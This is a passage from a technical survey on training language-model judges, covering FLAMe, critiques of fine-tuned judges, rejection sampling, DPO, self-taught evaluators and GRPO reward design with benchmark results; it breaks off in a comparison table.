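In July 2024, Vu and colleagues, most of them at Google, presented FLAMe, a family of judges that was the largest early test of SFT on human verdicts. They collected 5.3 million judgments from public datasets and grouped them into 102 training tasks. A task is one question about one kind of text, so a dataset with separate ratings for helpfulness, correctness and verbosity can supply several tasks. Comparisons and ratings made up more than half of the data. The rest included yes/no questions, such as whether a document supports a summary, and requests for written explanations.

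The researchers excluded labels from models such as GPT-4 because those labels can be wrong and because using them raised legal concerns. Some items weren't based on human opinion. In the coding tasks, for example, the judge had to choose between a correct program and a buggy one.

Some tasks had far more data than others. The researchers sampled each task in proportion to its size but counted no task as larger than 65,536 (2¹⁶) examples. With this cap, a task with a million examples comes up 13 times as often as one with 5,000, instead of 200 times as often.

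They then fine-tuned PaLM-2-24B, a Google model already tuned to follow instructions, for 30,000 steps of 32 examples each. The model was therefore trained on 960,000 examples, which covered at most 18% of the collection.

The main test was RewardBench (the predecessor of RewardBench 2), in which a judge picks the better of two responses. PaLM-2-24B scored 62.9% before this training and 86.0% after it. Another 50 steps on 400 examples, drawn from four datasets already in the mixture and covering chat, reasoning and safety, produced FLAMe-RM, which scored 87.8%. Most of this last gain came in the Chat Hard category, which rose from 66.2% to 75.7%, while ordinary chat fell from 94.7% to 92.2%.

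The researchers also looked for a more efficient mixture. They took a partly trained copy of FLAMe, trained it further on one task at a time for up to 3,000 steps, and recorded which RewardBench categories improved. They gave a weight of 100,000 to tasks that helped in general, 30,000 to tasks that helped in one category, and 3,000 to most of the others. A few tasks that were especially useful in weak categories got 200,000. PaLM-2-24B reached 87.0% after 5,000 steps on this mixture, using about 1/25 as many examples as FLAMe.

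That saving excludes the training needed to find the weights. Trials on all 102 tasks could take up to 306,000 steps, ten times as many as FLAMe's own training, although Vu and colleagues note that the trials could use smaller models. The researchers also used RewardBench results to choose the weights, so the 87.0% isn't an independent test score. On the other 11 benchmarks, the reweighted model did worse than the original FLAMe on seven, better on three and equally well on one.

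### How FLAMe compared with prompted models

Vu and colleagues tested the judge on 12 benchmarks covering 53 evaluation tasks. They kept 11 out of the training data. The twelfth, HelpSteer, had new examples of tasks the judge had trained on.

They report that FLAMe beat all the prompted models they tested, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, on 8 of the 12 benchmarks. This count takes the best of three FLAMe variants each time. The original FLAMe alone came first on five, one of which was HelpSteer and another RewardBench, where it led GPT-4 by 0.1 points. Prompted models won on the remaining four benchmarks even against the best variant:

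| Benchmark | What the judge assesses | Best FLAMe variant | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness | 91.4% | 94.6% (GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus) |
| LFQAEval | Long answers to questions | 74.2% | 77.0% (GPT-4) |
| LitTrans | Translations of literature | 69.5% | 72.7% (GPT-4o) |
| Dipper | Paraphrases | 48.3% | 50.6% (Claude 3 Opus) |

To save money, the researchers used at most 256 examples per task, except on RewardBench. A score near 70% on 256 examples has a margin of error of almost 6 points, so these narrow losses and some of the wins could be due to chance.

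RewardBench is larger, but it has shortcuts that a judge could learn. Vu and colleagues found that the preferred response was the longer one in 79.1% of the ordinary chat pairs but only 6.5% of the mathematics pairs. In the safety category, the word "sorry" was much more common in preferred responses than in rejected ones. They advise against relying on this benchmark alone.

FLAMe also did well on CoBBLEr, a test of six biases on which lower scores are better. It averaged 0.13, compared with 0.31 for GPT-4 in results from 2023. Its order bias was 0.08 against GPT-4's 0.23, and its length bias was 0.03 against 0.06. The gap was widest when the judge could see the names of the models that had written the responses (0.09 against 0.79). Self-preference also accounted for much of the difference (0.38 against 0.78), but that comparison is hard to interpret because FLAMe hadn't written any of the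 responses. FLAMe did worse on one test, in which sentences claiming that most people preferred a particular response influenced it somewhat (0.18) but had no effect on GPT-4 (0.00).

Using the judge to pick the best of ten programs written by the code model CodeGen-16B also raised the share of problems solved from 21.2% to 31.1%. A perfect judge would have raised it to 46.9%.

### The case against fine-tuned judges

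*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, March 2024), which appeared four months before FLAMe, tested PandaLM, JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus, which was trained to apply rubrics. It argued that fine-tuned judges do well on their own test sets but can't replace GPT-4 in general.

They began by running the judges on each other's test sets:

| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test |
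|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% |

GPT-4 came first on all three tests, although it had an advantage on JudgeLM's because it had produced the labels. Auto-J beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test, so the fine-tuned judges were not always best on their own tests. A change of format hurt performance more than a change of test did. JudgeLM and PandaLM had learned only to compare responses, and when they scored single responses, their scores correlated at about 0.4 with the gold scores, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4's.

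The other tests looked at specific weaknesses:

- **Longer conversations.** The four judges had trained on single exchanges. On MT-Bench, where conversations have several turns, they scored between 48.7% and 55.2%, and GPT-4 scored 66.9%.
- **Attractive wrong answers.** LLMBar includes four sets of pairs in which the worse response is more fluent or more detailed. PandaLM, JudgeLM and Auto-J scored between 16.5% and 46.8% on these sets, below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4 scored between 64.2% and 76.6%.
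- **Particular criteria.** On questions from HaluEval, a test of whether judges can spot made-up facts, Auto-J scored 58.3% and GPT-4 72.5%. Auto-J did no better with a prompt about factual errors than with its usual prompt (59.6%).
- **Changes to the prompt.** When the researchers asked JudgeLM and PandaLM to explain their reasoning before the verdict, both kept to the format they had learned. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt lowered JudgeLM's score on its own test from 82.4% to 68.6%.

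Some of Huang and colleagues' own results count against their conclusion that these judges have lost the general ability to follow instructions. On SALAD-Bench, a safety test, a prompt about safety raised Auto-J's score from 71.8% to 86.9%. Worked examples also lowered GPT-4's score on PandaLM's test from 75.8% to 64.9%, so that problem isn't limited to fine-tuned judges.

Their explanation is that fine-tuning on a single task turns a language model into a classifier for that task. To test this, they trained three new judges on JudgeLM's data. One wrote its verdict as text, another had a classification layer in place of the text output, and the third was DeBERTa, a classification model about 20 times smaller. The judges scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, and their verdicts resembled each other more closely than they resembled GPT-4's. This is good evidence that the ability to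 write text contributed almost nothing on that test. It doesn't show that training destroyed the ability, because models that learn from the same labels tend to agree anyway.

Huang and colleagues still see a use for fine-tuned judges as a cheap first stage. They measured a judge's uncertainty about its output, subtracted the uncertainty of the same model before fine-tuning, and sent the less confident half of the cases to GPT-4. Across four test sets, this raised JudgeLM's average from 69.7% to 77.5%. GPT-4 alone averaged 78.9% but cost twice as much in API fees.

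### Does a wider range of tasks solve the problem?

FLAMe was trained on 102 tasks in several formats, so it should be less vulnerable to these criticisms than a judge trained on a single task. Vu and colleagues didn't repeat Huang and colleagues' tests, and HaluEval couldn't test FLAMe on unfamiliar material because it was part of the training data. Vu and colleagues' other results partly show whether FLAMe is less vulnerable.

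Training on varied formats does seem to help, as Zhu and colleagues show on a small scale. JudgeLM-7B scored 75.9% when trained and tested without reference answers. Its score fell to 73.1% when it was given a reference answer at test time, even though a reference should make the task easier. After training on a mixture of examples with and without references, it scored 76.9% without one and 80.4% with one. FLAMe takes the same approach with a wider range of formats, training on comparisons, ratings and yes/no questions.

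Training also improved FLAMe's fact-checking on datasets it hadn't seen. On LLM-AggreFact, which tests whether a model can tell if a document supports a claim, its score rose from 54.8% to 81.1%, about level with GPT-4's 80.6%. However, the task itself was familiar, because many of FLAMe's training tasks required the same judgment about other texts.

Training on varied examples helped less with attractive wrong answers. RewardBench's Chat Hard category tests for this problem, and most of its pairs come from LLMBar, the benchmark on which the earlier judges did badly. PaLM-2-24B scored 61.2% on Chat Hard before training and 66.2% after 30,000 steps on the full mixture, still well below GPT-4's 74.3%. The 400 extra examples used to produce FLAMe-RM, a small, balanced selection of comparisons, then added 9.5 points, more than the hundreds of thousands of varied examples had.

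On tasks further from the training data, FLAMe hardly improved. Its score for choosing between lines of poetry fell from 54.2% to 53.6%, and its score on paraphrases stayed at 48.3%. Training on a broad mixture therefore seems to produce a judge that works on new datasets of a familiar kind, but there is much less reason to expect good results on kinds of judgment that the mixture leaves out. A developer who needs one of those should add examples of it.

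### What has replaced these judges

None of these models is a competitive judge today. On JudgeBench, where JudgeLM-7B and Auto-J did poorly, Xu and colleagues report a consistent accuracy of 55.7% for the smaller FARE judge and 64.3% for the larger one. On FLASK, a set of responses that humans scored from 1 to 5, the correlation with human scores was 0.35 for Auto-J and 0.61 for the smaller FARE judge.

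Much of that progress comes from better starting models. gpt-oss-20b scored 59.4% on JudgeBench with only a prompt, so training it as a judge added about 5 points. Prompted frontier models score higher still, with GPT-5 at 84.9% in the same comparison.

FARE's training data is broad like FLAMe's, with 2.5 million examples, five kinds of task and many older human-labelled datasets, but the main training method is rejection sampling on the model's own judgments. For the smaller judge, SFT on judgments by the larger Qwen2.5-32B was only the first stage. It scored 48.3% on JudgeBench after this stage and gained another 7.4 points from training on its own judgments.

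Fitting a judge to human verdicts no longer requires changing the whole model. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (November 2026) trains a short sequence of input vectors and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Removing those vectors restores the original model, so a developer can match one group of annotators without permanently losing the general abilities that Huang and colleagues found missing in the early judges.

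## Learning from correct and incorrect judgments: rejection sampling and DPO

Most gold labels come without an explanation, so a developer who wants a judge to reason before its verdict has the correct verdict for each training example but not the reasoning. To get the reasoning, the developer can sample several judgments of each example from a language model and use the gold label to check which ones reach the right verdict.

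### Sorting judgments by verdict

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, give an example in which a user wants "ravioli" in bold in a sentence about last night's dinner. Response A bolds both "ravioli" and "salad", while response B bolds only "ravioli", so the gold verdict is "B". Suppose a model writes four judgments of this pair, three ending in "B" and one in "A".

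Rejection sampling keeps one of the three correct judgments as a target for SFT and discards the rest. DPO also uses the incorrect judgment, pairing it with a correct one. If all four judgments correctly end in "B", rejection sampling still has a target, but DPO has no incorrect judgment to form a pair. If all four incorrectly end in "A", neither method can use the example.

As with pairs built from checkable answers, DPO needs harder examples or more samples when the model is usually right.

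### Rejection sampling at scale

Xu and colleagues used rejection sampling to train the FARE judges on 2.5 million examples. They repeated four steps:

1. Take a batch of new examples with the same mix of tasks as the whole dataset.
2. Have the current judge write four judgments of each example.
3. Keep one correct judgment per example, chosen at random, and drop the examples that have none.
4. Fine-tune the current judge on the result, starting with examples it judged correctly all four times and ending with those it got right only once.

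The easy-to-hard order made almost no difference to pairwise judging but helped a lot with finding mistakes in individual steps of a solution. Xu and colleagues chose this method over copying a teacher model because a teacher's judgments differ from what the student would write. They also thought reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO required too much compute and were too fragile for millions of examples.

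About 1.4 million examples came from existing datasets. The researchers made the rest by inserting errors into correct function calls (the commands a model uses to run a tool) or by sampling up to 20 responses to questions with known answers.

Prompting gpt-oss-20b, the starting model for the larger judge, shows how much the training added:

| Benchmark | What the judge must do | gpt-oss-20b | FARE-20B |
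|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | Ignore differences in style | 89.9 | 90.5 |
| PPE Correctness | Tell right answers from wrong ones | 71.7 | 74.4 |
| ProcessBench | Find the first mistake in a solution | 73.9 | 84.4 |
| When2Call | Assess whether a model should call a tool | 61.3 | 76.7 |

The biggest gain was in tool use, for which the researchers had made specific training data. On RM-Bench, the smaller FARE judge scored 79.2%, slightly below the ordinary prompted Qwen3-8B (79.9%). Rejection sampling seems to help most with kinds of judgment that the starting model hasn't learned.

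Rejection sampling also shares a weakness with all SFT on long targets, which is that the verdict is a tiny part of the text and so contributes little to the loss. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) combines rejection sampling with a second loss that applies only to the verdict and rewards the model for getting it right.

### The DPO loss

Rejection sampling never shows the judge a mistake. DPO does, through this loss:

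L = −ln σ( β × [ ln( p(j⁺|x) / p₀(j⁺|x) ) − ln( p(j⁻|x) / p₀(j⁻|x) ) ] )

- x is the input: the instructions, the question and the responses.
- j⁺ is the judgment with the correct verdict, and j⁻ is the one with the incorrect verdict.
- p is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole judgment.
- p₀ is the probability from the reference model, a frozen copy made before DPO began.
- β is a positive number that controls how far the model tends to move away from the reference model.
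- σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry loss.

The expression in square brackets is the log-ratio margin. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the correct judgment from −120 to −118 and lowers that of the incorrect one from −118 to −121. The log-ratios are 2 and −3, so the margin is 5. With β = 0.1, the loss is −ln σ(0.5) = 0.474, down from 0.693 before training, when both log-ratios were 0.

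This is the Bradley–Terry loss with β times the log-ratio in place of the score. With β = 0.5, a margin of only 1 would give the same loss of 0.474, so a smaller β lets the model move further before the loss levels off.

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the two judgments, so it can decrease even as the model becomes less likely to write the correct one. If the correct judgment's log-probability falls by 3 and the incorrect one's falls by 8, the margin is still 5 and the loss is still 0.474. Developers often add an SFT loss on the correct judgment to prevent this. Yu and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.2.

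### DPO on 680,000 pairs

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, trained the SFR-Judge models on 680,000 pairs. A teacher, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote 20 judgments of each example, and the researchers sorted them by verdict. They made three kinds of pair:

- Critique pairs (70%) contain a correct and an incorrect judgment, each with its reasoning.
- Verdict pairs (15%) contain the same judgments without the reasoning, so the whole training signal falls on the verdict.
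- Deduction pairs (15%) reverse the task. The judge reads a finished judgment and has to reconstruct the responses it assessed. The preferred output is the original text, and the rejected one is a smaller model's attempt at reconstructing it.

The loss was DPO plus SFT. The researchers compared versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge on pairwise judging, yes/no questions and ratings:

| Training | Pairwise accuracy | Yes/no accuracy | Correlation with gold ratings |
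|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 82.4% | 0.55 |
| SFT only | 73.2% | 82.8% | 0.66 |
| DPO and SFT, no verdict pairs | 76.3% | 84.3% | 0.68 |
| DPO and SFT, no deduction pairs | 80.3% | 84.8% | 0.70 |
| DPO and SFT, all pairs | 80.9% | 85.4% | 0.68 |

Learning from mistakes mattered most for pairwise judging, where SFT alone added 1.9 points and the full method added 9.6. For ratings, SFT alone provided most of the gain. The deduction pairs had little effect, but removing the verdict pairs lowered pairwise accuracy by 4.6 points, which suggests that dilution is a problem even for a judge that writes out its reasoning.

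The 70-billion-parameter judge averaged 84.3% on seven pairwise benchmarks, compared with 76.8% for GPT-4o. One of the seven, PreferenceBench, comes from the same project as some of the training data. Without it, the lead shrinks from 7.5 points to 5.8. On every benchmark except RewardBench, the researchers ran each judge with the two responses in both orders and reported the better result, so these averages don't show order bias.

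Wang and colleagues then trained the 8-billion-parameter judge on another 12,500 pairs to assess answers that should follow a supplied document. Lower values of β made the judge more specialised but slightly less accurate in general. At β = 0.01, it scored 55.6% on ContextualJudgeBench, a test of this skill. The best judge trained on the same pairs directly from Llama 3.1 8B scored 45.2%, so the earlier broad training had made the specialisation more effective.

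### A warm-up, then the hard cases

Yu and colleagues matched SFR-Judge-70B's score of 92.7% on RewardBench with a 32-billion-parameter model and only 40,000 judge-training examples. They started from pairs of responses with known labels and had GPT-4o judge each pair in both orders.

If GPT-4o chose the gold response in both orders, its judgment could go into the SFT set. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on about 20,000 such examples to teach it to analyse responses step by step. For DPO, they used the response pairs that GPT-4o got wrong or judged differently in the two orders. The newly trained judge wrote six judgments of each pair, and the researchers matched correct ones with incorrect ones to make about 20,000 DPO pairs. The incorrect judgments therefore came from the judge itself, whereas those used to train SFR-Judge came from its teacher.

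| Model | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, prompted | 87.0% |
| Base model with SFT | 87.7% |
| Instruct model with DPO | 91.8% |
| Base model with SFT, then DPO | 92.7% |

Most of the gain came from DPO. Doubling the DPO data to 40,000 pairs did not clearly improve the results. A 7-billion-parameter version, however, needed more data (73,000 examples) and reached only 88.2%.

RewardBench overstates this judge's ability. Xu and colleagues later measured its consistent accuracy on JudgeBench at 46.9%, compared with 55.7% for the much smaller FARE-8B. Yu and colleagues had also used RewardBench to decide how much data to include.

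Another problem with sending the hard cases to DPO is that many of them may be labelling errors. Suppose 10% of the gold labels are wrong, and GPT-4o is right 85% of the time, independently of those errors. GPT-4o then disagrees with the label on 22% of pairs (0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.15), and the label is wrong in 39% of those. Among the pairs where they agree, only 2% of the labels are wrong. Rejection sampling therefore tends to filter out bad labels, which end up concentrated in the hard cases used for DPO. Checking some of the disagreements by hand would show how serious this is for a given dataset.

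How much each stage contributes also depends on the starting model. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models with SFT and then DPO on judgments of HelpSteer3-Preference. SFT barely changed Qwen3-8B's consistent accuracy (53.6% to 53.8%), but DPO then raised it to 62.9%. Llama 3.1 8B gained more from SFT, which raised its consistent accuracy from 45.2% to 54.1%, than from DPO, which brought it to 60.0%. A later section covers a more controlled comparison of SFT and DPO by Singh and colleagues.

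### Training without human labels

A developer can also avoid collecting verdicts by making one response worse on purpose. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, did this with 20,582 real user requests:

1. A language model answers the request. This is the better response.
2. The model writes a related but different request and answers that one well. Its answer becomes the worse response to the original request. For example, if the user wants a packing list for a week in Norway in winter, the worse response might be a good packing list for a week there in summer.
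3. The judge writes 15 judgments of the pair, and the researchers keep one that chooses the better response.
4. They fine-tune the original model on these judgments, use the result to write new judgments, and repeat.

Asking the model directly for a bad response led to a lower RewardBench score after one round, 80.7% compared with 83.8% for the altered requests.

Over five rounds of training on synthetic pairs, Llama 3 70B improved from 75.4% to 88.3% on RewardBench. Training on HelpSteer2, an earlier set of human labels, gave 85.6% after one round and 87.0% after four, compared with 87.7% after four rounds on synthetic pairs. The two sources were therefore about equally useful on this benchmark.

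The largest gain was in Chat Hard, from 58.9% to 84.2%. Many of the worse responses in LLMBar, the main source of those pairs, were made in much the same way, by answering a slightly different request. Gains on human preferences were smaller. Agreement with people on MT-Bench rose from 77.8% to 78.9%, and consistent accuracy on HelpSteer2's validation set rose from 56.5% to 60.6%. The method also depends on a starting model that already judges reasonably well, and such models have usually been trained on human preferences.

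*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied a related idea to vision-language models (VLMs), which take images as well as text. For image descriptions, the model created the worse response by rewriting its own description with wrong details, such as a different colour or number of objects. For questions with short answers, it answered 16 times. The most common answer, if it appeared at least five times, became the better response, and a different answer became the worse one. The filter kept a pair only if the judge chose correctly in both orders.

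After four rounds, an 11-billion-parameter Llama model had improved from 0.38 to 0.54 on VL-RewardBench and from 0.50 to 0.54 on Multimodal RewardBench. The share of data that passed the filter grew from 19% to 43%. The VL-RewardBench score fell from 0.52 to 0.49 in the third round, and the researchers used the benchmarks themselves to decide when to stop. Safety scores hardly moved (0.32 to 0.33), probably because a judge trained this way learns to spot the kinds of flaw its developer inserts, and none of these involved harmful content.

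### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

All these filters check only the verdict, not the argument for it. In the ravioli example, a judgment might pick response B because its formatting looks more professional, without mentioning the extra bold word in response A. Rejection sampling could still select that judgment as a training target, and DPO could use it as the preferred judgment in a pair.

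A judge choosing between two responses will often be right by luck. If it guesses at random, it will be right at least once in four tries 94% of the time. Yu and colleagues and Lin and colleagues required the judge to choose correctly with the responses shown in both orders, which cuts the chance that a guess passes from 50% to 25%. This doesn't help against a judge that consistently prefers the neater response, because it will give the same verdict in both orders.

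Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared the reasons 19 models gave for their verdicts with those of human annotators. In one example, a user wanted adverts of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the right response. o3 gave three of the annotators' four reasons, including that the other response never named the game and broke the length limit. o3-mini gave none of them. It praised the emoji and a heading that claimed the adverts were under 100 characters, but didn't count the characters.

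Across the dataset, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's reasons matched the annotators' almost 50% less often. Even the best models recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. A low match doesn't prove bad reasoning, because a model can have good reasons that the annotators didn't mention. But the example shows that comparing accuracy alone can miss a serious difference.

Filtering by verdict doesn't always produce poor explanations. SFR-Judge was trained without checking whether the teacher model's reasoning supported its verdicts, yet the 70-billion-parameter version scored 93.1 on a GPT-4-based measure of factual accuracy, compared with 83.2 for critiques written by people. However, a factually accurate critique may still give no good reason for its verdict.

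Sun and colleagues developed DeCert, a method that scores the reasoning as well as the verdict. It uses language models to check whether the claims are true and follow from each other, whether they cover the important differences between the responses, and whether they are enough to justify the verdict. The reasoning score Q is the geometric mean of the three results, so one bad result pulls it down sharply. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43, while their ordinary average is 0.63. The total score is:

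(O + λQ) / (1 + λ)

O is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one. Because λ is between 0 and 1, a correct verdict always outranks an incorrect one. When all eight sampled judgments are correct, DeCert pairs the best-reasoned one with the worst-reasoned one, provided the gap between them is large enough. Ordinary DPO would have to skip these examples, which supplied about 3,000 of DeCert's 8,000 pairs.

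Compared with training on verdicts alone, DeCert raised Qwen3-8B's score on RM-Bench from 73.5% to 76.2% and its consistent accuracy on JudgeBench from 48.3% to 52.0%. The JudgeBench gain is only 13 pairs, but Llama 3.1 8B improved by similar amounts on both benchmarks. Some of the improvement may come from having more DPO pairs.

The reasoning changed more than the verdicts did. Non sequiturs fell from 21.5% to 3.3%, though vague claims that a response was correct remained common, falling from 35.0% to 25.1%. The researchers also changed an important detail in responses and checked whether the judge's explanation changed accordingly. For the Llama judge, it did so 88.9% of the time with DeCert, up from 64.5%. This is better evidence than a well-written explanation because it shows that the explanation depends on the response's content. It still doesn't establish that the stated reasons produced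 the verdict, and the models that score the reasoning can also miss certain kinds of errors.

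## Reinforcement learning with the correct verdict as reward

DPO usually works from pairs of judgments that the developer collected before training. In online reinforcement learning, the judge writes new judgments during training and earns a reward for each one whose verdict matches the gold label. The developer supplies the questions, responses and labels, and nobody has to write explanations. Most judges of this kind use GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 to train models in mathematics.

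### One GRPO step

Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Think-J*, give an example in which a user wants the numbers 9.01, 9.9 and 9.11 in descending order. Response A has the right order. Response B is better presented but puts 9.11 first. The gold verdict is "A", and a training step on this example has four parts:

1. Sample a group. The judge writes eight judgments of the same pair. Suppose six end in "A" and two in "B".
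2. Score them. A program reads only the verdicts and gives 1 for "A" and 0 for "B".
3. Normalise within the group. Each judgment's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Here the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each correct judgment gets (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = +0.58 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 = −1.73.
4. Update the judge. Training makes the text of the correct judgments more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to the advantages.

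Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, give the quantity that GRPO maximises in the last step:

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|jᵢ|) Σₜ [ min( ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ ) − βD ]

- G is the number of judgments in the group, and |jᵢ| is the number of tokens in judgment i.
- Aᵢ is the advantage of judgment i.
- ρᵢₜ is the new probability of token t divided by its probability when the judge wrote it.
- ε limits how far one update can usefully move a token. With ε = 0.2, raising a token in a correct judgment from 0.50 to 0.60 counts, but going beyond 0.60 adds nothing.
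- D measures how far the judge has moved from the reference model, and β sets the penalty for moving.

Every token in a judgment gets the same advantage. A false statement in a judgment that reaches the correct verdict therefore becomes more likely along with the rest of the text, unless it appears more often in judgments that reach the wrong verdict.

If all eight judgments give the same verdict, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0, so the judge learns nothing from the group, even if all eight verdicts are wrong. Like DPO, GRPO therefore needs examples that the judge gets right only some of the time.

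### How Dr. GRPO differs

In 2025, Zichen Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), a variant that removes two divisions from the formulas above.

The first thing Dr. GRPO removes is the division by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the example become +0.25 and −0.75. The change matters most for lopsided groups, where the standard deviation is small. If only one of eight judgments matches the label, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65, compared with +1 for a correct judgment in an evenly split group. Under Dr. GRPO, the two values are +0.875 and +0.5. A lone match can mean that the judge answered a hard question correctly, but it can also mean that the label is wrong, in which case GRPO pushes the judge strongly towards the mistake.

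The second is the division by each judgment's length. Under GRPO, a wrong judgment of 200 tokens is penalized 1.73 / 200 = 0.0087 per token, and one of 1,000 tokens is penalized 0.0017 per token. This can train the judge to write longer judgments when it is wrong. Dr. GRPO weights all tokens equally.

### Rewards for a verdict

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the 0/1 reward to train a family of judges at Meta. Chen, Li and colleagues trained their RM-R1 judges with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The choice makes no difference in GRPO, because normalising either reward gives the same advantages.

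J1's 8-billion-parameter judge scored 44.9% on JudgeBench when trained with an added penalty for wrong verdicts, and 42.0% without it. On FollowBenchEval, a set of 205 pairs about following detailed constraints, it scored 42.0% with the penalty and 48.3% without it. Since the two rewards should produce the same advantages, these differences probably come from chance variation between training runs. Other differences of a few points on small benchmarks may also be due to chance.

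A format reward gives points for putting the reasoning and the verdict where the program expects them. Neither J1 nor RM-R1 benefited from one. In Think-J, however, a badly formatted judgment loses 0.5 points, and removing this penalty lowered the 32-billion-parameter judge's RewardBench score from 90.5% to 79.4%, below the 86.5% that the starting model scored with only a prompt. A developer can tell whether a format reward is worth adding by counting how often the program fails to find a verdict.

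The 0/1 reward does little to discourage order bias, since a judge that always answers "A" still gets 0.5 on average. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore put both orders of each pair in the same training batch and tried a consistency reward, which is 1 only if the judge is right in both orders, so a judge that always answers "A" gets 0.

They also trained a pointwise judge, which, like a scalar reward model, can't have order bias. It scores each response from 0 to 10, and it earns 1 if the gold response gets the higher score. Ordinary pairwise labels are enough for this, so nobody has to decide what a 7 means. The table shows consistent accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter versions, with a tie counted as an error:

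| Judge | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, prompted | 30.2% | 32.3% |
| Pairwise, trained on one random order | 38.3% | 36.6% |
| Pairwise, trained on both orders | 39.1% | 42.0% |
| Pairwise, both orders and consistency reward | 43.9% | 45.4% |
| Pointwise, prompted | 42.9% | 46.3% |
| Pointwise, trained | 53.8% | 57.7% |

The consistency reward made the judge more consistent but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On PPE Correctness, with the answers shown in a single order, its accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 59.2% without the reward. Much of the pointwise judge's lead over the pairwise judge comes from the format, because the prompted pointwise judge already beat the prompted pairwise one by 13 to 14 points.

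Pointwise scoring did worse on the human-preference part of PPE, where the 70-billion-parameter pointwise judge scored 50.6% and the pairwise one 66.3%. Averaging 32 scores per response raised the pointwise result to 65.1%.

### Rewards for a score

When the gold label is a score from 0 to 9, the reward can depend on the size of the error. One option is:

reward = 1 − error² / 81

The largest possible error is 9, so the reward runs from 0 to 1. An error of 3 earns 0.889, and an error of 1 earns 0.988, barely less than the 1 earned by an exact score.

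How much this matters depends on the rest of the group. If six of eight judgments are exact and two are off by 1, dividing by the standard deviation stretches the small gap, and the advantages are again +0.58 and −1.73. If four are exact, three are off by 1 and one is off by 6, the large error dominates the mean and standard deviation. The advantages are then +0.41, +0.33 and −2.64, so GRPO reinforces the near misses almost as strongly as the exact scores. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its advantages in the first group would be only +0.003 and −0.009. A linear reward, 1 − error/9, penalizes an error of 1 nine times as heavily.

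Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, combined several rewards for a judge that scores two responses from 1 to 10. The judge earns 1 point for correct formatting and 2 for ranking the responses correctly, and it loses 1.5 for failing to. It earns another point if both scores are exact, or 0.6 if the ranking is right and the two errors add up to no more than 2. A final 0.2 goes to a correct ranking in which the gap between the scores is at least as wide as in the gold label. If the gold scores are 8 and 5, the totals are:

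| Judge's scores | Format | Ranking | Closeness | Gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| 9 and 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| 7 and 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 5 and 8 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The judge gets more reward for exaggerating the gap by a point than for understating it by a point, which nudges it towards confident scores. Removing the closeness and gap rewards lowered the 7-billion-parameter judge's agreement with people on PandaLM's test set from 78.3% to 75.8%. On the pairs that people hadn't called ties, agreement fell less, from 83.6% to 82.4%. A bonus for longer reasoning didn't change overall agreement, but it lowered the F1 score from 75.1% to 71.3%.

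Huang, He and colleagues had their judge state how strongly it preferred a response, on a scale from 1 to 3. They kept the scale short because the judge had drifted towards extreme values during training. Adding a reward for the right strength raised the 32-billion-parameter judge's RewardBench score from 89.5% to 90.5% but lowered the 7-billion-parameter judge's from 85.3% to 84.5%. When the strength reward had half the weight of the verdict reward, the scores fell to 74.8% and 78.3%, respectively. Extra rewards can therefore lower a judge's scores if they compete with the reward for the correct verdict.

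### How much reinforcement learning adds

Two more systems were trained with reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) introduced DeepSeek-GRM, which uses self-principled critique tuning. This method trains the judge to write principles for the question at hand, critique the responses against them and then give scores. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge trained at Amazon and released that August. The judge writes out a discussion between several imaginary evaluators before giving its verdict.

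The table compares each judge with its starting model and with the closest version that had no online reinforcement learning (RL). Distillation here means SFT on reasoning that stronger models wrote.

| Judge | RL examples | Test | Prompted starting model | Without online RL | With online RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1, 8B | 22,000 | RewardBench | 69.5% | 83.0% (DPO) | 85.7% |
| JudgeLRM, 7B | 100,000 | PandaLM | 64.0% | 73.6% (SFT) | 78.3% |
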